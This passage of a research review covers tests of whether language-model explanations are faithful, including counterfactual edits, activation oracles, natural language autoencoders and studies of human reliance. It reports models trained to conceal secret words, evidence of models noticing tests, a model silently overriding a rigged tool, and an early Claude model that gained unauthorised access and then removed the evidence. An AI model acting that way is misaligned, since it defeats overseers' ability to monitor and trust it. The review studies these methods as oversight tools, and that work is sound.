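The film-review classifiers show another limit. If a language model changes the reviewer's opinion of the acting from good to bad, it will almost certainly replace the word "excellent", and model B will switch to "negative". The experiment would seem to confirm that the opinion of the acting matters to model B, which responds only to the word. Replacing "excellent" with "superb" would show which one matters, because the review would still praise the acting, but only a researcher who already suspected the word would think of trying it.

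### Comparing what explanations cite with what mattered

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used edits of this kind to test explanations directly. They calculated two numbers for each concept in a question:

- The *causal effect* is the average change in the target's answers, measured by KL divergence, when the researchers change or remove the concept.
- The *explanation-implied effect* is how often the explanations suggest that the concept influenced the answer.

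The faithfulness score is the correlation between how much a concept matters and how often explanations cite it. A score of 1 means explanations cite more important concepts more often, and a score near zero means there is no such relationship.

In one test, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with somewhat different strengths. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited the candidates' skills, character and ages. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations mentioned sex in either version.

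Another question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One was asking for help with measurements and the other was checking the oven temperature. The question asked which man was generally incompetent, and allowed "undetermined" as an answer.

| Concept | Effect on GPT-3.5 | Cited by GPT-3.5 | Effect on GPT-4o | Cited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
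| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models often chose the man who was asking for help. His actions were as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity cannot have been the whole reason for the original answers. Matton and colleagues infer that the mention of wealth had triggered safety training that discourages potentially harmful answers.

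The table also shows why the score alone isn't enough, because the higher-scoring model, GPT-3.5, has a social bias that its explanations rarely reveal. It scores 0.72 because its explanations cite the concept that mattered most, but they almost never mention wealth, which mattered nearly as much. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to name the man asking for help, who was now rich.

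Across 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The uncertainty is large. For example, the plausible range for Claude's medical score is 0.01 to 0.59. One medical question described a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and then refused food and treatment. Removing the description of her mental state on arrival changed Claude's answers more than removing any other concept, but Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects.

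Matton and colleagues tested self-explanations, but their method would also work for explanations written by another model, because it measures causal effects from the target's answers, whoever writes the explanation. An explainer that saw only the nursing question and the answer would probably also cite skills and age but not sex, and the edits would reveal that omission too. An explainer given the results of the edits could report that the answer depended on sex, which few readers would guess from the question.

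The method also has limits. GPT-4o, which identified the concepts and wrote the edits, sometimes made mistakes. Concepts that usually occur together are hard to separate by changing one at a time. And because KL divergence measures the size of a change but not its direction, an explanation can score well by citing the right concept even if it gets the direction of the effect wrong. The sign check that He and Martens used would catch that error.

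### Adding the opposite of an explanation

Some explanations rely on facts that the input doesn't contain, so researchers cannot test them by editing the input. *FaithLM* (2024) proposes adding the opposite of the explanation instead. In its example, a model answers "no" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer, and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. A language model reverses this to "similar poles pull each other closer", and the researchers add the reversed statement to the question. The target now answers "yes", so the test treats the original explanation as faithful. In symbols, if E is the explanation and ¬E its opposite, the score is

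f(x) − f(x given ¬E).

*FaithLM* also uses the score to improve explanations. The explainer, either GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, receives its earlier attempts with their scores and writes a new explanation intended to score higher. This repeats until the target changes its answer, for up to 20 rounds. The scores rose well above those of ordinary self-explanations on all three datasets in the study.

However, the magnet example doesn't show that the target used the fact about similar poles to reach its original answer. Any model that accepts what its prompt says will answer "yes" after reading that similar poles attract, even if it originally answered "no" because it had memorised the answer. *FaithLM* describes the added statement as compelling the target to follow the contrary information. The test therefore shows that the statement is relevant to the question and that the target accepts what its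 prompt says. A model that rejects false statements in its prompt creates the opposite error, because it may keep its answer even if it had relied on the fact about similar poles.

Selecting explanations by this score makes the problem worse, because it favours whichever statement is most disruptive when reversed. In the extreme case, the explanation only repeats the answer, as in "positive poles cannot pull each other closer", and reversing it gives the target the answer "yes". Hase and colleagues tried to remove this leakage from their measure of predictive value.

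*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a similar test. A model answers a question with its own explanation in the prompt as a supporting paragraph. It then edits the explanation as little as possible to make it support a different answer, and answers the question again in a new session with the edited explanation. If the answer changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. But the explanation is in the prompt both times, so the result shows how far the model follows a paragraph it is given, not what led it to its answer when there was no such paragraph.

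### The target's written reasoning

An explainer could also use the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. This reasoning was the most helpful material in Hong and Roth's prediction tests. A separate model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning that Anthropic shows to users, so those summaries are outside explanations of this kind.

An accurate summary of a model's reasoning can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer, because written reasoning need not match the computation behind the answer. *RFEval* (2026) therefore tests only for consistency that an observer can check. It identifies the position taken in the reasoning, in any explanation that follows and in the final answer. If the position changes, it checks whether the later text points to a specific premise or step that justifies the change.

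A developer with access to the full reasoning could check a summary much as He and Martens check an explanation against a table, by extracting each consideration from the summary and looking for it in the reasoning. Users don't have the full reasoning, but they can still test the summary against the target's behaviour. If a summary gives an applicant's experience as the deciding factor, a user can change the experience, submit the application again and see whether the answer changes.

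### Explaining why an agent acted

Language models also explain the choices of *agents*, programs that take a series of actions to reach a goal. An agent's *policy* is the rule that selects its action in each situation. Explanations of an agent's choices usually include claims about the situation, for example that a move was the safest or that an alternative led to a dead end. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests whether language models get such claims right.

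The researchers chose seven environments small enough to analyse exactly. These included a slippery four-by-four grid with holes to avoid, the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, and others that involved scheduling jobs or controlling the water level behind a dam. A *model checker*, a program that examines every state an environment can reach, calculated the exact probability of reaching the goal after each possible action. The researchers then asked language models which action was best or worst, which of two states was safer and whether a group of states included a dead end. They compared the answers with the exact results, so nobody had to judge how convincing an explanation sounded.

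On the test cases selected for difficulty, Qwen3.5 was right 85% of the time and Gemma 4 31B 70%. Random answers were right 51% of the time, and the small model Gemma 3 1B only 43%. On randomly selected cases, Gemma 3 1B scored 55%, about the same as random answers. Scores also varied widely between environments. Qwen3.5 got 99% on the river-crossing puzzle, which is famous enough that the solution may have been in its training data, but only 59% on job scheduling, where random answers got 53%.

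Gross and Spieker argue that an explainer must pass these tests to explain any policy faithfully. That is true of explanations that call an action safe or optimal, but not of all explanations. If a policy always moves right, an explainer can report this accurately without knowing whether moving right is good, just as someone can describe model B without being able to judge a film.

Passing is not sufficient either, because the questions concern the best possible behaviour in the environment, not the policy of a particular agent. Gross and Spieker note that the same approach could check claims about a specific policy, but their experiments did not include any. Suppose an agent moves right and the explanation is that this was the safest route to the exit. The model checker can confirm that the route was the safest, but this does not show that the agent chose it for its safety. The agent might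 always move right, even towards a hole.

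## Giving the explainer the model's internal activations

An agent that always moves right and an agent that looks for the safest route can make the same moves on every grid a researcher tries. But the agents' networks compute those moves differently, so their activations will normally differ. An explainer that receives the activations as well as the input and the answer can therefore explain the two agents differently.

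It is harder to tell whether the explanation does depend on the target, and in the right way. An ordinary language model cannot read activations, so researchers have to train the explainer to turn them into words. Its explanations therefore reflect whatever that training rewards.

### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a retrained copy of the target model that answers questions about the target's activations. Karvonen and colleagues use it in three steps:

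1. They run the target on a text and record its activations at one layer, one for each token (a word or piece of a word).
2. They write a prompt for the oracle containing the layer number, a placeholder symbol for each activation and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. While the oracle processes the prompt, they add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder. The oracle then answers in words.

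If *v* is the recorded activation and *h* the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, the sum is

h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of *h*. This gives the added activation the same length as the one it joins, so the oracle can handle activations from different layers and sources.

The training set had about a million examples. Some questions were about hidden instructions the target had received ("What is the assistant's tone?"), and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In a third group, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the recorded ones. The researchers could check all these answers against the texts and instructions, but nobody has a comparable answer key for why a model gave its answer.

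Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never said it. From activations on texts that didn't contain the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for reading a network's internals. Another model followed instructions given in code, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. However, on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that needs no access to the internals, such as having the target complete a sentence beginning "The secret is".

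### Natural language autoencoders

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to turn data into a code and then rebuild the data from the code. In the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the code is a description in English. It consists of two modified copies of the target model, a *verbalizer* that turns an activation into text and a *reconstructor* that turns the text back into an activation. Each round of training has four steps:

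1. The researchers run the target on a passage and record an activation *h* at one layer and one position.
2. The verbalizer receives *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description *z* made up of four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor receives *z* but not *h*, and produces an estimate *ĥ*.
4. The researchers calculate the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². They adjust the reconstructor to make this error smaller, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error.

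This method needs no answer key, because the original activation is the standard of success. The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output *h̄*, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If using the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. These scores measure how close the reconstructed activations are to the originals, so an FVE of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

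Minimizing the reconstruction error does not require the descriptions to be readable. Untrained copies of the target wrote nonsense when they received an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained them on summaries of many passages, written by Claude Opus 4.5. The verbalizer was trained to produce each summary from the target's activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This alone brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. In later training, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from how it wrote after this first round. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose.

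The summaries have the same problem as outside explanations, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from the passage alone. It was told to list the features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and to concentrate on what the model must be "thinking about". For a passage on Korean history that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the model had to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. This is a sensible guess about any competent language model, but Claude had no information about this one. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating explanations based only on the text. Later training changes what it writes only where the change improves the reconstruction or keeps the style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

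### Descriptions that only restate the text

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *text inversion* for a related failure. An oracle can work out which words were near the recorded activation and paraphrase them, without reporting anything deeper about the target's state. For example, if the target hesitates after writing about modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the target is unsure about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have recovered only the topic. Similarly, an oracle might find the praise for the acting in model B's activations even though the praise had no effect on model B's answer.

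Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a limit on what any such description can add. Let *x* be the text, *h* an activation, *E* the description and *T* a fact that the text settles, such as which city it mentions. Then

I(E; T) ≤ I(h; T) ≤ I(x; T).

The description is produced from an activation that was itself computed from the text, so it can't hold more information about the text than the text does. Anyone who can read the text therefore doesn't need the description to learn what the text says. The description can only add information about what the text leaves open, such as which part of it changed the target's answer.

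*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post by Jakkli and colleagues, describes tests in which recovering the text would not help the oracle. In one test, Qwen 3 32B received either a complete problem or a version missing necessary information, such as a swimming pool's length and width. The researchers found neutral phrases in its reasoning that could occur with either version, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations from those phrases. The words were therefore identical even though the target's situation differed. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and when nothing was missing, it still reported missing information 59% of the time.

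In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it. It kept producing the same few numbers, including "10" and "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. It was also poor at detecting when the target had changed its answer to please the user, scoring 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier trained on the same activations scored 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, so that figure is probably too high.

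These tests were small and used publicly released oracles for Qwen models, and the oracles did show some ability to read activations. When the researchers added a slight "pirate" pattern to the target's activations, its output barely changed. A language model that read the output detected no difference, but the oracle did. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also reports that oracles improved modestly, with fewer invented details and vague answers, when trained on data they could not handle by text inversion alone.

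An oracle can also ignore the activations and answer from knowledge it shares with the target, since it began as a copy of the target. Qwen models have learned facts about the Tiananmen Square protests that they refuse to discuss. The oracle for these models could reveal such facts, but it sometimes revealed more when the researchers gave it no activations. Its training appeared to have weakened the censorship it inherited from the target.

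An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words. A post on the same work describes retrained oracles that failed to name one concept and were usually confident in their wrong answers. The original oracle could still name the concept, and a simple classifier could still detect it inside the retrained oracles.

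NLAs are less exposed to text inversion because their descriptions are too short to reproduce the long passages that the activations come from, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the passage word for word. The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General claims about the topic were more often right than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so it is unknown whether these patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

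### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a description explains anything. They consider an activation that responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description might mention these words and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part *identifies* the activation, and the second part *characterises* what it does. The reconstructor only has to find the right activation, and the first part may be enough for that. If so, a researcher could delete the second part, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would hardly change.

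Similarly, for the film review, the explanation "The review contains the word 'excellent', and the model is weighing its praise against its complaints" might be enough to reconstruct one of model B's activations. Only the first half would be true, and the reconstruction error might not reveal that the second half is false.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the characterising part can also affect the reconstruction. But the score then depends on where the words move the estimated activation, so a false statement that moves it to the right place scores as well as a true one.

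They contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and researchers found internal features that seemed to represent Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The replacement should not have had this effect if Texas had played no part in the computation. A reconstruction test does not include such a replacement. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how the model got from the question to the answer.

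One result from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to count against this argument. When they deleted individual claims from descriptions, deleting true claims made the reconstruction worse than deleting false ones did. However, the effect was noisy, and all of these claims were about the text. False claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated false claims, as one would expect if claims improve the reconstruction by being close to the right topic. And the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although it should have fallen if the training rewarded truth.

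The argument matters most when NLAs are used to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested, which is one of their main uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 positions from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The share of responses counted was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion in its output. In ordinary coding sessions the share was 4%. The rate rose and fell as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the relevant internal pattern, and it tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic.

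Šekrst and Geld reply that these checks show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that the state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or the format of benchmark questions would differ in the same way. This objection is sound, but the result is still useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model treats tests differently. The developer now knows which state to examine and can check whether changing it changes the model's behaviour.

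### Checking the claims one by one

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on each specific claim. The audit used a released NLA for the open model Qwen 2.5 7B. For each claim *c* in a description *z*, Dingeto changed only that claim to a false alternative and calculated

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed),

where *r* is a reconstruction score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A claim counts as *grounded* if changing it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold.

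The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims were grounded (4.2% with the loosest threshold and 1.6% with the strictest). Rewording a description barely changed its score, but hiding its content words lowered it sharply. The score therefore depended mostly on the general meaning of the text.

Two per cent is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic that was definitely present in the activation only 28% of the time. Many specific facts also seemed to be missing from the activations, since simple classifiers recovered about 6% of specific facts and 18% of the general meaning after correction for chance. When a fact is missing from the activation, a verbalizer that states it confidently is guessing. "Grounded" here means only that the reconstruction depends on the claim. Dingeto did not test whether the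 claims describe how the model reached its output.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes, for which the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed *private codes*, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "mirror" when a story contains a lamp. A reconstructor trained alongside it can learn that "mirror" means a lamp, but a human reader will think the story contains a mirror. A separately trained reconstructor relied far less on the coded wording.

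It is unclear how common such codes are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in the Claude NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in an NLA for Gemma 3 12B but not in one for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions help a reader tell a true account from a false one. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account and several fluent false versions with one or two details changed. A judge model then ranked the accounts. Its score was its improvement over a judge given the wrong evidence, as a share of the possible improvement. With the NLA descriptions, the judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% with the conversation itself. The descriptions were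 much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from than for checking details of that conversation, as Šekrst and Geld's argument would predict.

Those accounts were about the conversation, which an auditor could read directly. Denamganaï's last experiment addressed a process-level question that the conversation doesn't settle, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them learned little about its influence. Translating the activations into words had lost most of the relevant information.

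### The same text and different models

The clearest evidence for activation descriptions comes from keeping the text fixed and changing the model, which is the fair version of the sanity check for saliency maps. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned three versions of each model, training each version to conceal a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") while giving hints about it. All three versions then processed the same prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of the words.

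The descriptions named the version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions in the prompt, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. This difference must have come from the activations. Text inversion cannot explain it, because the text was the same for all three versions. The verbalizer's own knowledge cannot explain it either, because the researchers used the same verbalizer for every version and had not retrained it on any of them.

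So the equation from the sceptical argument, I(E; M | x, y) = 0, does not hold for explanations of this kind. But naming a concealed word is easier than explaining an answer, because these models had been trained to make one word relevant to everything they wrote, whereas an ordinary answer may depend on many small influences. The descriptions also show that the word "moon" is active in the model, but not how it affects a particular hint.

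Some of the case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues come closer to explaining an answer. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was given an arithmetic problem to solve with a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence the output, supported this account.

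In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user spoke Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. An explainer given only the prompt and the Russian reply would have had little basis for suggesting this cause. But the researchers chose these cases, and independent evidence confirmed the explanations, so they show that the method can find the right explanation, but not how often it does.

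Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions can also reveal information that the target model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. They gave the model either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight of the activations it had produced while processing the text. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried.

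The descriptions cannot have contained information that was missing from the text, because Denamganaï's inequality rules that out. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the texts, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B, so an outsider who wants to know about the writer would do better to give the text to a stronger model. The descriptions are more useful to an auditor studying Qwen3-8B, because they indicate that its activations contain clues about the writer that it does not use well when asked directly.

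Bazzani and Mossing also found that further training can make descriptions less useful. Results on all of their tests improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or the method used to answer a mathematics problem, even as the reconstruction continued to improve. This supports the view that the reconstruction score measures something other than explanatory value. In a short final phase, they rewarded the verbalizer for true claims about the text and penalised it for false ones. This made its claims about the text substantially more accurate, but did not help the descriptions reveal whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

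They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a finding that several methods based on activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Denamganaï's classifier did detect a hint's influence in activations, so the information is not always missing. So far, though, reading activations has not improved the predictions that some researchers use to judge explanations.

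### Editing a description to change the output

A researcher can test a description by changing it and using the reconstructor to change the model to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the end of that line, the descriptions suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The test had three steps:

1. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, and made matching changes such as "carrots" to "cheese".
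2. The reconstructor turned both versions of the description into activations. Subtracting the original from the edited one gave a direction, Δ.
3. The researchers added this direction to the model's real activation *h* at the end of the line, giving h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where α sets the strength of the change.

The change worked about half the time, meaning that the couplet ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstructed "mouse" version had no effect on this model. The plan may be spread over several words or matter more at another layer, or the reconstruction may be too imprecise.

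Adding anything related to mice might make a model write "mouse", but a second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but it could see in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. The edit contained no instruction to write odd numbers, so its effect on the answer was indirect. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

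Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments connect the descriptions to states that affect the output. They argue that the evidence comes from the intervention rather than the reconstruction score, and that it does not show whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. They propose routinely checking descriptions with the same procedure. If editing a claim about what a state does has no effect on the reconstruction, researchers should label the claim "unverified". If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. This would make some process-level explanations testable, though a success rate of about half in a simple case suggests that many tests would be inconclusive.

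### Whether a model reads its own activations best

Activation oracles and NLAs both start as copies of the target, so they are not outside explainers in the usual sense. Li and colleagues tested whether starting as a copy matters by training several models to explain the same target, Llama-3.1-8B. The main task was to describe *features*, which are directions in the space of activations. For example, if a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the explainer should answer "city names". The training labels came from an existing automated method.

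An outside model's activations may differ in length from the target's, so the researchers gave it a *projection*, a learned table of weights that converts the target's activations to the right length. For Llama-3.1-70B, they tried a projection that started from random weights and one they had first trained to match the two models' activations on the same texts.

Higher scores in the table are better. The first column of scores measures how well the explainers' descriptions of new features match the reference labels. The other two measure how well the descriptions predict where a direction will be active, the second for complete activations and the third for the difference between two activations. The explainers had not trained on either of these.

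| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Match with reference labels | Complete activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

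Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did. On complete activations, Qwen3-8B and both versions of the 70B model did worse than copying the label of the most similar feature. The researchers trained the 70B model with a lighter method, but this doesn't account for the gap, because Llama-3.1-8B did just as well with the same method.

Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of privileged access. The table also suggests a simpler explanation, that an explainer benefits from having activations similar to the target's, whether or not the two are the same model. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. Aligning the activations in advance removed much of the 70B model's disadvantage and raised its score on complete activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Similar activations would also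 explain how the verbalizers in the study by Torrielli and colleagues could read models that were fine-tuned after the verbalizers were trained.

In another experiment, the explainer received no activations, so similar activations cannot explain the result. The target, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer was given the question and had to predict how the answer would change without the hint. After training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 8.9% of the time. Like the smaller self-explanation advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, Qwen3-8B's advantage over Llama-3.1-8B may only show that a copy of the target has much the same knowledge and makes much the same guesses.

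The feature descriptions also have the limitation that Šekrst and Geld identified. A description such as "city names" covers which inputs make a direction active, not how the model uses that direction. The explainers also learned the mistakes of the method that produced their training labels. When much depends on such explanations, Li and colleagues recommend checking them with more rigorous methods.

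### How Anthropic uses these tools

Anthropic's researchers use NLAs mainly to form hypotheses, although the company's public announcement was subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for recurring themes and confirming important findings by other methods. According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers used NLAs while training Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases in which it appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to a system and then removed the evidence. The NLA's descriptions described this removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

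Describing a model's activations at every position takes too much computation to be practical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that auditors can often describe far fewer positions. On three of their four datasets, choosing 5% of positions by their place in the conversation kept about 96% of the success rate achieved by describing them all.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic nevertheless wants to monitor models' activations. The statement, published in December, describes a shift away from the long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and towards work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason for monitoring activations is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier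 Claude models at solving problems this way, so someone who reads only its written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly.

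## What explanations do to the judgement of those who read them

Most people who receive a model's answer see only text, never the model's activations. The main argument for giving them text-level explanations is that reasons drawn from the text help them check whether the answer is right. Researchers can test this by showing some readers the answer alone and others the answer with an explanation, then comparing how often each group reaches the correct conclusion.

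The outcome depends on how readers treat right answers and how they treat wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *r* the share of right answers that readers accept, and *s* the share of wrong answers that readers correct. Then

reader accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × s.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and readers without explanations accept 80% of its right answers and correct 50% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%. If explanations lead readers to accept 90% of the right answers but correct only 30% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 78%, even though readers miss more of the model's errors. Accepting a model's wrong answer is called *overreliance*, and an average over all answers can hide it.

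### More acceptance of right and wrong answers alike

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the two effects separately. They gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered the questions and was right half the time. ChatGPT wrote Theta's explanations after the researchers told it which answer to support, so it was in the same position as an outside explainer that receives a question and another model's answer.

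| What participants saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Participants accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Links increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, so they improved overall accuracy more than explanations did. Explanations also made people less curious. When a wrong answer had no links, adding an explanation reduced the share who said they would ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

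A larger comparison found that explanations did not improve accuracy. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone had a high income. Everyone saw the person's details and GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than without one, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

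These participants had little chance of catching an error by reading carefully, because the details, which included a student's study time and absences, didn't settle whether the student had passed. An explanation that cites regular study may be true of the record and still support a wrong prediction.

Explanations can also change confidence without changing accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students solved visual pattern puzzles in three stages. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence was about the same before and after they saw the AI's answer (3.66 and 3.61 out of 5), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Half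 of the explanations were in prose and half were heatmaps of the image, so this result is not specific to prose.

### When the explainer has to defend a wrong answer

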